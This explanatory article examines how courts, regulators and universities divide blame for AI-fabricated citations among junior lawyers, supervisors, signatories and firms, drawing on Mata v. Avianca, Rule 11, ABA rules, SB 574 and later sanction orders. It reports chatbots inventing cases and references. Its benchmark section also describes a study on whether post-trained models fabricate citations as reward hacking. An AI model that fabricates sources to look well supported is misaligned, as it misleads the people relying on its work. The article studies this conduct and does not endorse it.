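# How Institutions Assign Responsibility for AI-Caused Errors Across Levels of Seniority

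## AI errors at work and who can be made to answer for them

An AI-caused error is a false or harmful output or action of an AI system that a person or organisation relied on, passed on or allowed to happen. One well-documented kind is the fabricated citation, a reference to a court case, study or quotation that does not exist. Lawyers have filed them in court and researchers have published them in journals. When one is discovered, an institution (a court, professional regulator, university or employer) has to decide who answers for it and whether to impose a sanction, from a warning or failed mark to a fine, dismissal or expulsion.

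Deciding who is responsible for an AI error is rarely simple, because several people usually handle a piece of work before it does damage. A trainee may have typed the prompt, a manager may have approved the draft, and someone else may have signed it. These people also differ in seniority, meaning their rank and the training, authority and duty to supervise that come with it.

### Mata v. Avianca

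In 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, decided *Mata v. Avianca*, the first such case to attract wide publicity. Roberto Mata had sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit for such claims under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed legal authority for the argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit.

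Schwartz had about thirty years' experience, all in state courts. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then to "provide case law", then to "show me more cases". ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, the names of three real judges and a page reference in the law reports.

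Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not open any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of them. LoDuca forwarded that reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing.

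In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. LoDuca then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching excerpts of the invented opinions. One of them, *Varghese*, began as a claim over a death and turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for the full decision without finding it, but the affidavit left that out. Schwartz first admitted using ChatGPT on 25 May, after Castel had threatened sanctions. He described it then as a "supplement" to his research, but conceded at the hearing that it had been the research.

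This later conduct mattered because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself. In that situation, the governing case law required subjective bad faith, which covers knowing falsehood and deliberate avoidance of the truth but not carelessness. If Avianca had asked for the sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the document, and if they had not, an objectively unreasonable filing would have been enough.

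Castel found that LoDuca, who had not used ChatGPT, acted in bad faith from the original filing onward, because he signed it without making any inquiry even though he knew Schwartz was working outside his field. Schwartz, who had used ChatGPT, acted in bad faith mainly through his April affidavit and the misleading explanations that followed. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would have been unreasonable but not bad faith. He also observed that if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April, "the record now would look quite different." He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions.

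### From the tool to the court

*Mata* involved two veteran lawyers and no junior ones. In a larger firm, more people would handle the same citation, and each would know something different about it.

| Who handles the citation | What they know | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's maker | That the model can invent references | Build the tool to return nothing when it finds no matching record |
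| The junior who drafts | That an AI tool supplied this case | Look the case up in a database and read it |
| The supervisor who reviews | The junior's experience and deadline, though perhaps not the use of AI | Ask how the junior found the cases, and ask for a copy of each |
| The lawyer who signs | That a signature vouches for the contents | Refuse to sign until someone produces every case |
| The firm | Which databases, training and checks it has paid for | Buy adequate research access and require a citation check before filing |
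| The opponent and the court | Only the finished document | Search for the case, at their own expense |

Every row has nearly the same remedy, which is for somebody to open the cited case. The rows differ more in information and authority. The junior knows most about where this particular citation came from, but cannot extend the deadline or buy a better database. The firm can do both, but has probably never heard of the citation. The people in between may assume that someone earlier has already checked it, as LoDuca did with a colleague of more than 25 years.

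A run of good output may weaken the check further. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lawyer who finds the first paragraphs of a draft accurate will relax just before the invented case appears. They derive the sudden switch to bad output from a much simplified mathematical model of one component of a language model. They did not test any readers, so the point about lawyers is a conjecture, though it is plausible and fits the way people spot-check.

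### Four things called responsibility

Everyone in that table might be "responsible" in some sense. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the word's different senses with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces. The captain was responsible for his passengers because of his post, and responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking led to it. The courts then found him legally responsible.

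Responsibility for an AI-caused error has four senses that are useful to keep apart. One is causing the error. In *Mata*, ChatGPT's output and Schwartz's use of it both caused the false filing. Another is holding the role that should have caught the error. LoDuca took on that role when he signed the filing, although he had written none of it. Lawyers call a duty like his non-delegable, meaning that it stays with its holder even when someone or something else does the work.

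Having to explain the error is a separate burden. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Castel's orders required an explanation first from LoDuca, then from Schwartz and the firm. The last burden, payment or punishment, fell on all three, even though Castel made no separate finding of bad faith against the firm.

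*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats AI systems as able to have tasks but not duties, because they are neither legal persons nor moral agents. Responsibility beyond the task itself therefore falls on people and organisations, if it falls on anyone. Scholars call a harm for which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility a "responsibility gap". Madeleine Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed despite having had little control.

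Who pays also depends on the basis of liability. Under fault liability, a claimant must show that the person was careless or meant harm. Strict liability needs no proof of carelessness, so a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it took every precaution. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs its employees commit in their work. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, explains that the employee's wrong becomes the company's. The American rule that Castel applied similarly makes law firms share liability for their lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

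In England and Wales, liability for harm caused by AI normally depends on fault. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, according to which strict liability generally applies only where AI is part of a tangible product. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI system negligently, but nobody can be vicariously liable for the system itself, because it has no legal personality.

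### Three tests of consistency

People who complain that institutions treat junior and senior people inconsistently may be applying any of three standards, which can conflict: the same rule for everyone, a higher duty for senior people, or responsibility in proportion to control over the error.

Suppose a first-year lawyer drafts a brief with an AI tool the firm permits, leaves in one invented case, and does not mention the tool. The supervising partner opens five of the thirty cases cited, finds them genuine, and approves the brief.

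If anyone who puts a document forward must check every citation, both broke the rule and should receive the same sanction. If senior people owe a higher duty, the partner should receive the heavier sanction, because the partner had the experience to expect such errors and the authority to demand copies of all thirty cases. If responsibility depends on who had more control over the error, the junior should receive the heavier sanction, because the junior chose the tool, knew where the case came from, could have looked it up in minutes, and withheld the one fact that might have made the partner check more carefully.

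If the partner had instead told the junior to use the tool and allowed an hour for the whole brief, most of the control would have been the partner's. The control test would then give the opposite result, while the other two tests would give the same results as before. Rank is therefore only a rough guide to control, and an institution that sanctions by rank will sometimes punish the person who was less able to prevent the error.

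The single joint penalty in *Mata* is weak evidence that courts treat lawyers equally regardless of seniority, because Judge Castel assessed each lawyer's knowledge and conduct separately before imposing it, and both lawyers were senior.

### Why better models have not ended the problem

Schwartz used ChatGPT within months of its release. Models have improved a lot since then, but they still get legal questions wrong. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions. The best scored 7.78 out of 10 on the Thai Bar Council's grading scheme, even with a tool for searching the statutes. That score covers legal reasoning in general, so studies that count invented references measure the problem in *Mata* more directly.

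Newer AI models do not always fabricate fewer legal citations than older ones. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The fabrication rate fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so its rate does not describe today's best systems.

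In the medical paper *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of the 26, at 10.2%, partly because it declined about half the prompts. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. These rates do not apply to tools that can search the web, which should do better.

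A newer model can produce more fake references per response even when a smaller share of its references is fake. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of four Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, on research mathematics. The share of references that were fake roughly doubled in one pair, more than doubled in another, stayed flat in a third and fell in the fourth. The number of fake references per response rose in all four pairs because the newer models cited much more.

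Asking a model for citations can lead it to fabricate them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open-weight models with and without a request for citations. The request sharply increased fabrication in models that had gone through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, but not in the raw models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. One possible explanation is that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, since checking the sources is slow and expensive. Naboulsi considers this unproven because the same pattern would appear if the models were simply obeying the request.

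Looking up a case name will not reveal some errors, such as citing a real case for a point it does not support. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave six inexpensive language models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. When the correct holding was missing and "none of these" was the right answer, the models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of items. In real filings, one public tracker had listed 2,203 court matters by autumn 2026, of which 933 involved a real authority that did not support the point. Specialist products do not remove the need to read the case. Demir cites an October 2026 matter in which the person who wrote the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

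These errors matter more because many later readers miss them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and, by comparing unmatched references with the level before chatbots, estimated that four large collections would take in 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. About 79% of the non-existent references in papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. Among biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after editing and peer review.

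## What the written rules say about juniors, supervisors and signatories

Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata* under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers most papers that lawyers file in American federal civil cases. A lawyer who presents such a paper certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Signing, filing, submitting and later relying on a paper all count as presenting it. A lawyer who defends a colleague's brief at a hearing therefore certifies the same things as the colleague who signed it.

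The standard is objective. A court asks what inquiry a reasonable lawyer would have made, so a lawyer who honestly believes ChatGPT is a search engine can still breach the rule. Castel's bad-faith test in *Mata* was an exception. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), Justice O'Connor wrote for a five-justice Supreme Court majority that the objective standard bound even a client who signed a court paper. Under today's rule, clients who have lawyers can't be fined for unsupported legal arguments, so those fines fall on their lawyers.

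Under Rule 11, every lawyer who signs makes the same promise, whether a first-year or a senior partner, and none can pass the duty of inquiry to a colleague or a machine. A court may also sanction a junior who drafts without signing, because the rule covers anyone "responsible for the violation", and the firm normally shares the sanction. Richmond (2025) writes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without thinking about any of this.

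Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions, in which the parties argue over what evidence each must hand over. The committee that drafted the exemption expected the separate discovery rules to deal with misconduct there, but those rules do not cover false statements of law in a motion. Citing an invented case therefore breaches Rule 11 in a motion to dismiss but not in a motion to compel documents. Judges can still use local court rules and their inherent powers, as a federal judge in the Northern District of California did in *Hill v. Workday, Inc.* (2026). That judge's standing order on AI also covers people who help prepare a filing but never appear in court, and requires anyone using an AI tool to keep records, such as their prompts, that could prove compliance.

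### Supervisors and the people they supervise

The rules of professional conduct set the duties that depend on a lawyer's rank. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body, publishes Model Rules, and each state adopts its own version and disciplines lawyers who break it.

Model Rule 5.1 covers managers and supervisors. Missouri's version, the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* (1985), requires partners to make reasonable efforts to set up policies that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers will follow the rules. A direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the junior follows the rules. Partners and supervisors are responsible for the junior's violation only if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing.

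The partner in the earlier example opened five of the thirty cases in a junior's brief and missed the invented one. Because the partner did not know about the fake, the partner is not responsible for the junior's violation in Missouri. The partner may still have broken the separate duty to supervise if checking five cases was not a reasonable effort. Checking five of the thirty at random gives only a one-in-six chance of finding a single fake, which is a poor check if the partner had any reason to suspect AI use.

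New York is stricter. Its version of Rule 5.1, which the judge Linda Kevins quotes in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (2026), also makes partners and supervisors responsible for a violation they *should have known* about in time to prevent it. The firm itself has a duty to supervise, too. How much supervision is reasonable depends partly on the junior's experience, so a supervisor must do more for a beginner. According to a comment to the Missouri rule, a supervisor's duties leave each lawyer's personal duty unchanged, including the beginner's.

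Model Rule 5.2 covers juniors who act on orders. Under Minnesota's version, published by the Revisor of Statutes as *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer*, orders are generally no excuse, but a junior may follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. Lawyers might reasonably disagree about whether the firm may put a client's documents into a particular AI system, but not about whether a cited case exists. When a question has only one reasonable answer, the official comment treats senior and junior as equally responsible.

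Under the comment, a junior who files a frivolous document on a supervisor's instructions also commits no violation unless they know it is frivolous. A trainee who files a partner's AI-written brief, unaware that its cases are invented, could rely on this in a disciplinary case. It would help much less under Rule 11, which requires a trainee who signs the brief to have made a reasonable inquiry, so a court could still sanction them.

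Ignorance also matters more under some conduct rules than others. In California, a lawyer breaks the rule on candour to the court only by *knowingly* making a false statement. A lawyer breaks the state's competence rule only through intent, recklessness, gross negligence or repeated failure, so one merely careless citation may not be a breach. New York's competence rule has no such threshold.

Model Rule 5.3 extends the duties of managers and supervisors to cover help from nonlawyers. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) applies to anyone "employed or retained by or associated with a lawyer". This wording fits a paralegal or outside contractor better than software. The ABA's ethics committee nevertheless drew on Rule 5.3 in Formal Opinion 512, its July 2024 guidance on generative AI, by comparing AI tools with outsourced work.

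Under that opinion, managers should set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors should see that lawyers and other staff are trained and follow the rules. How much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task, but before filing court papers, lawyers must review the output, including its citations, and correct any errors. The opinion is advisory and sets no separate standard for junior lawyers. Its main effect on seniority is to make it harder for partners to defend themselves by saying that nobody at the firm had considered AI.

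In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority has one code for individual solicitors and another for firms. Under the individual code, solicitors who supervise others remain accountable for the work those people do, and must supervise it effectively. This is broader than the American duty to make reasonable efforts, because it covers the junior's work as well as the quality of the supervision. The code for firms requires an effective system for supervising clients' matters.

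Most barristers, the specialist advocates who argue in the higher courts, are self-employed, and their rules place more responsibility on the individual. Under the Bar Standards Board's handbook, barristers are personally responsible for their work and must use their own judgement, whatever their client, instructing solicitor or employer thinks. They must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court. A barrister who receives a list of cases from a solicitor therefore cannot rely on the solicitor's name on it instead of reading the cases.

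### Promising reliability and promising authorship

None of these rules requires the lawyer who signs a brief to have written it. In a 2018 opinion that Kevins quotes, the New York City Bar Association's ethics committee considered lawyers who copy passages from other people's briefs. It concluded that a signature is "a commitment to take responsibility for the contentions in the brief", not a claim of authorship. Copying without credit is therefore not automatically deceptive, although a lawyer who copies a passage also takes responsibility for its mistakes. Partners have long signed work that juniors wrote, and the legal system depends on this practice.

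A student's essay is meant to show what the student can do, so the examiner needs to know who did the work. The University of Oxford counts it as plagiarism to present AI-generated material as one's own, unless the university has authorised its use in that assessment. Stanford's default policy treats help from generative AI like help from another person. Students may not use it to complete a substantial part of an assignment, and they should disclose anything beyond incidental use. Individual teachers can set other rules.

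The same use of AI can therefore break one set of rules and not the other. Suppose an AI tool writes a legal argument, and the person who asked for it reads every cited case and corrects every mistake. A lawyer could file that argument under Rule 11, but a student who submitted it as unaided coursework would commit misconduct, however carefully they had checked it.

If a teacher permits AI and the student declares using it, an invented case in the essay does not break the student's promise of authorship. The student may lose marks for it, or face a separate charge if the university treats false references as fabrication. But a lawyer who files the same invented case risks a sanction, even if they openly disclosed using the tool.

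A partner who signs a junior's AI-assisted brief and a student who submits an AI-written essay have both put their names to text they did not write, but only the student has claimed to have written it. This difference makes it harder to argue that institutions punish students for what they let professionals do. The argument is stronger when both documents cite an invented source, because their readers then rely on something false.

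The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors must disclose how they used AI, check its output and take responsibility for the result. The machine-learning conference ICLR adopted a similar policy for 2026. Authors must disclose their use of language models and remain responsible for everything in the paper.

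Under the medical editors' recommendations, supervising a research group does not by itself qualify someone as an author, so a laboratory head who contributed nothing else should not be listed. Every listed author must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, at least by ensuring that somebody investigates doubts about its accuracy. A senior scientist who is listed therefore shares responsibility for the paper's references, even if a doctoral student compiled them.

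Judges are more like lawyers than students, since law clerks often help draft their judgments. Under official guidance in England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name, but they generally need not describe the research behind a judgment. The ABA's Model Code of Judicial Conduct requires judges to make their staff act consistently with the judge's own obligations. Judges may not delegate the decision itself. A new California statute, SB 574, applies the same principle to private arbitrators, forbidding them to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

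### Doctors and employees

In medicine, most of the responsibility falls on the person treating the patient. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency, which works with the national boards that regulate doctors and nurses, advises that practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use. They must apply their own judgement to AI output and check any clinical notes that an AI tool writes for them. Regulatory approval of a tool does not remove these duties. Practitioners must also understand a tool well enough to use it safely, so pleading ignorance of what it could do is more likely to show a breach of duty than to excuse an error. The guidance does not reduce these duties for junior doctors, even though they have little say in which systems their hospital buys.

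Employers can write more detailed rules because they choose the tools and can train the people who use them. The New York state courts, for example, have an interim AI policy for their own judges and staff, which appears in the New York Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). Kevins quotes its warning that users should independently verify AI content even when it comes from an established legal research platform. The report supported this with a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, who found that Westlaw's AI product hallucinated in 33% of its responses and the Lexis product in 17%. Their figures date from 2024, and both products have changed since.

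The warning sets a standard for checking but doesn't assign the task to anyone. If a clerk uses the tool and a judge adopts the draft, each could assume that the other has checked it. Professional rules avoid this problem by assigning the duty to a specific person, though that person sometimes has little control over the tool.

| Rule or guidance | Who answers | Does ignorance excuse? | Duty on supervisors | Duty on the organisation |
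|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Whoever presents the paper, and anyone else responsible for the violation | No, if a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the error | None specific to supervisors | The firm normally shares the sanction |
| ABA Model Rules 5.1 to 5.3 | Each lawyer, and managers and supervisors for their own failures | Sometimes, for a junior following instructions | Yes | Through its managers; directly in New York |
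| English solicitors' codes | The solicitor, and the supervisor for work done through others | No general exception | Yes | Yes |
| Oxford's plagiarism rules | The student | Partly: the disciplinary offence requires intent or recklessness | No | No |
| Medical journal editors' recommendations | Every listed author | No; authors must check AI output | Only if they are authors | No |
| ABA Model Code of Judicial Conduct | The judge | No general exception | Yes, for the judge's staff | No |
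| Australian guidance for health practitioners | The practitioner | No; users must understand the tool | No specific duty | Not made answerable |
| New York courts' warning to staff | Not specified | No; even specialist tools need checking | Not specified | Not specified |

The rules in the table are more consistent about the person who signs or submits the work than about anyone who supervised or contributed to it. They give lawyers' supervisors explicit duties but give teachers none. Leaving teachers out makes sense if an essay is supposed to be the student's own work, but less sense if the teacher told the class to use a tool without mentioning that it invents references.

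### New rules on checking citations

California has gone furthest in writing citation checks into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) attributes the need for the bill to a "steady stream" of cases in which lawyers and judges had carelessly relied on AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect in 2027, according to Maxwell's *New California Laws Taking Effect In 2027 Target AI, Social Media, ICE* (2026).

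The statute, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bans court filings from containing any citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) notes that, until a late change, the bill referred to "the" attorney responsible, which could have meant that the lead lawyer had to check every citation personally. The final wording seems to let one responsible lawyer, perhaps a junior, do the checking for the whole team. That is more practical for a large firm, but it makes it easier for a partner to leave the job to the person with the least time and authority.

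The partner could still be held responsible. The older requirement of a reasonable inquiry still applies to anyone who presents the document, and the firm normally shares responsibility, as under Rule 11. The new ban does not mention reasonableness, so a lawyer could break it by trusting a normally careful colleague who had checked nothing this time.

California lets a lawyer avoid a sanction under this section by withdrawing or correcting the document within 21 days, even when the judge raises the problem. The lawyers in *Mata* did not have that option. The section also exempts discovery motions, leaving the same gap as the federal rule.

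A separate part of SB 574 has no such exemption. It requires lawyers who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors, and to disclose their use of AI to the court for every document they submit. It also forbids them to "delegate the practice of law" to AI. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes this as a ban on "fully" handing over core work such as drafting briefs. The statute does not contain the word "fully", so courts may have to decide how much drafting a lawyer can leave to AI before it counts as delegation.

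The disclosure duty makes the rules for lawyers a little more like those for students. A Californian lawyer who files an AI-assisted brief without mentioning the tool will break the law, even if the brief contains no errors. Lawyers still do not have to write the document themselves, but they must now be honest about how it was produced.

Texas has proposed a narrower change. On 26 June 2026 the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) gave preliminary approval to a rewritten Rule 13 of the state's civil procedure rules. It invited comments until 1 September and may still revise the text. The draft strengthens the duty to verify filings and applies to self-represented litigants as well as lawyers, whereas California's new ban refers only to attorneys. Its official comment identifies fabricated authorities, quotations and holdings as the main concern, but treats verification as important whether or not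 anyone used AI. The comment excludes ordinary disagreements about what a real case means. That boundary will be hard to apply when an AI tool cites a real case for the wrong point.

Some federal courts in Texas have acted separately. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* describes a revision planned for December 2025, after the court saw more filings with unchecked AI output. At least one other federal district in the state requires lawyers who use generative AI in a brief to certify that use on its first page.

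In a passage that Kevins quotes, New York's court advisory committee concluded that the existing rules were sufficient, because anyone who signs and submits a paper already certifies that it contains no false material statement of fact or frivolous legal argument. The committee has a good point, since citing an invented case breached Rule 11 long before chatbots existed. A new, specific rule can still help a junior lawyer who has to tell a partner, shortly before a deadline, that nobody has read the cited cases.

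## Court orders on junior lawyers and their supervisors

American judges have applied these rules to several filings that lawyers of different rank worked on. Their orders often record who used the AI tool, who read the draft and who signed it, which shows how one judge treated each person involved in the same error. Some judges punished the supervisor more than the junior, others punished the junior more, and one fined them equally.

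### Supervisors who missed the error

In *Hill v. Workday* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), junior lawyer Katherine Cervantes drafted and signed her client's part of a July 2025 joint letter about a discovery dispute. Her part cited one case that did not exist and misdescribed another. Her firm had just gained access to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI research tool, and first used it on this letter. Cervantes asked a paralegal to check the citations and did not look up the invented case herself. Lenden Webb, who owned the firm and supervised her, was named in the signature block but had not read the letter.

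Cervantes first suggested in writing that Westlaw's citation-copying feature might have malfunctioned, then suggested at the hearing that she had made a pasting error. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang found a software fault highly improbable because none of the parties, docket number, date or court in the citation matched. He decided he did not need to trace the source of the error, since the real failure was that she had not checked the citation. In September 2025 he publicly admonished her, ordered four hours of training and made her circulate his order around her office, but he did not fine her. He gave her credit for her same-day reply, her regret, her eventual acceptance of responsibility, her firm's new training and her inexperience.

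Webb took much longer to respond. He missed the August hearing because he was taking a deposition, and he did not answer the September order to explain himself. He later said he had thought the judge wanted to hear only from the people who worked on the letter, and that court notices had stopped reaching him after the client took over his own case. Kang accepted these explanations, but in April 2026 he fined Webb $1,001, barred the firm from paying the fine for him, and ordered four hours of training, half of it on supervising junior staff.

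Kang based the fine on Webb's responsibility as counsel of record, Cervantes's supervisor and the firm's owner. The fine therefore penalized poor supervision rather than the missed hearing, although Webb's silence had kept him before the judge for months. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) described the case as apparently rare because the fine was for supervision.

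Kang wrote that a supervising lawyer should, at minimum, read every pleading and check its citations. That is stricter than California's conduct rule, which requires only reasonable efforts to see that juniors comply. A partner might satisfy that rule by having a reliable colleague check each brief. Kang also noted, "with some lingering concern", that Webb had described plenty of training for his staff but no new procedure for checking citations himself.

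Kang was lenient toward Cervantes and credited her inexperience. Two months later, in November, Webb told Kang that Cervantes had worked with him for seven years, through trials and arbitrations. Some of those years may have come before she qualified. If none did, the gap between the two penalties is harder to justify by experience alone.

Maria-Eleni Kiousenterlis, the junior lawyer in *Cassata v. Macrina*, had been a member of the New York bar for fourteen months when she filed a document defending an architect against a claim over a collapsed house. It contained two invented cases, an invented quotation and two real cases that did not support her points. She said she had copied much of it from another lawyer's brief on Westlaw, without noticing that a judge had already criticised that brief for citing non-existent cases. She denied using AI herself. Kevins was not convinced, but held that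 the filing was sanctionable whether or not she had.

Kiousenterlis's supervisor, Thomas Fleming, said he had seen no sign of a problem at his level of review. Kevins fined each of them $1,000 and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the opponent's legal fees. She also struck out the client's written opposition to the other side's motion. She considered Kiousenterlis's inexperience but refused to accept it as an excuse, quoting an earlier decision that trusting an experienced lawyer is no substitute for checking. That reasoning fits Kiousenterlis only loosely, because she had relied on a stranger's brief, not a senior colleague's instructions.

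Although the fines were equal, Kevins had separate complaints about Fleming. He told her that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff", even though his firm had recently acquired the AI version of Westlaw. She held that a lawyer in that position could not properly supervise a junior's use of it. Fleming and another senior lawyer had also revised the letter that Kiousenterlis sent after the opponent complained. In it, Kiousenterlis apologised for "citation inaccuracies" without admitting that any cases were invented, and Kevins found that the junior, the supervisor and the firm had all breached their duty of candour.

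The letter shows how a junior's name can be the only one the public sees on a decision that senior people helped to make. It went out under Kiousenterlis's name, and without Kevins's questions at the hearing, nobody outside the firm would have known who had edited it. Kevins did not refer anyone for professional discipline. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* calls the case striking partly because Kevins described troubling ethical lapses but still thought no disciplinary investigation was needed.

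### A partner's mistake

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the false citations came from a partner. The firm Butler Snow was defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system, against a prisoner's lawsuit. William Cranford, counsel at the firm, drafted two discovery motions. Matthew Reeves, a partner and assistant leader of the practice group, added five false citations that ChatGPT had given him. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second and approved it within about fifteen minutes. Neither Cranford nor Lunsford knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT.

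In a law firm, senior lawyers normally review and correct a junior's draft, but nobody in this group reviewed the corrections. Cranford said he did not typically check citations that his supervisors added, and Lunsford said he would not have expected Cranford to. Even strict supervision of juniors would not have caught this error. The firm's general counsel conceded that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even when a senior lawyer has sent it to them.

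Butler Snow (2025) asked the court to match any sanction to each lawyer's role. Reeves asked Judge Anna Manasco not to punish his colleagues for his mistake. She publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. They also had to send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. She imposed no fines, observing that the many cases she could cite showed that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers.

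Judge Manasco found each of the three lawyers' failures serious enough to count as bad faith. Reeves ignored repeated warnings and his firm's policy. Cranford signed without even a spot check. Lunsford did not verify the second motion or ask anyone else to, and he told the judge that this was his normal practice.

Manasco's treatment of a fourth lawyer, Daniel Chism, comes close to isolating the effect of rank. Chism, an associate, and Lunsford were both named in the signature block of the first motion, though neither had drafted or read it. Together they asked to be excused from the sanctions hearing. Manasco released Chism, noting that he had no supervisory responsibility and that nothing suggested he had let anyone use his signature. She held the request against Lunsford and considered his indifference worse because he was a practice leader.

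Even this comparison does not fully isolate seniority, because Lunsford had also approved the second motion and was the only lawyer on the team whom Alabama's attorney general had appointed to represent the state. But most of the differences between the two lawyers came with seniority, including Lunsford's authority, which Chism lacked, to decide how the team checked its work.

Manasco released the firm as well. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about invented AI output in June 2023 and required written permission before they used AI tools for research. After the hearing, it paid another firm to check its lawyers' past filings. According to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, 28 lawyers reviewed more than 2,400 citations and found no others that were invented.

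The retired judge Ralph Artigliere concludes in *When AI Policies Fail* (2025) that good policies can protect a firm without protecting its lawyers. That fits the result here, but the type of motion also helped Butler Snow. Because these were discovery motions, Rule 11 did not make the firm share the sanction, and Manasco would have needed to find that the firm itself acted in bad faith to sanction it.

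The policy required lawyers to get a practice group leader's permission to use ChatGPT for research, but the leaders did not need anyone's permission. Reeves, an assistant leader, needed permission and had not asked for it. In *Cassata*, the firm's handbook also had rules on AI, but they did not cover copying someone else's AI-written brief, and the firm paid.

### Drafters who received the heavier penalty

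In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, decided in Wyoming in February 2025, the lawyer who used the AI tool received the largest penalty. Rudwin Ayala of Morgan & Morgan used the firm's in-house tool to prepare a motion citing nine cases, eight of which did not exist. LawNext's *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025) reports that Judge Kelly Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his pro hac vice admission, the permission that lets an out-of-state lawyer appear in a single case. T. Michael Morgan, who supervised him, and Taly Goody, the local lawyer on the case, each paid $1,000.

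Morgan and Goody had not received the motion before Ayala filed it, but both had let him add their signatures. Rankin held that they could not delegate the duty to check it. The size of each fine matches fairly closely how much control the lawyer had over the error. Ayala chose the tool and could have looked up the cases, while Morgan and Goody could have prevented the filing only by insisting on reading the motion first.

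*Wadsworth* is less clear evidence that juniors suffer more than seniors. LawFuel's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief* calls Ayala an associate, but he was also the one who used the tool, so either his rank or his role could explain his treatment. All three lawyers benefited from admitting the problem, withdrawing the motion and paying the other side's fees.

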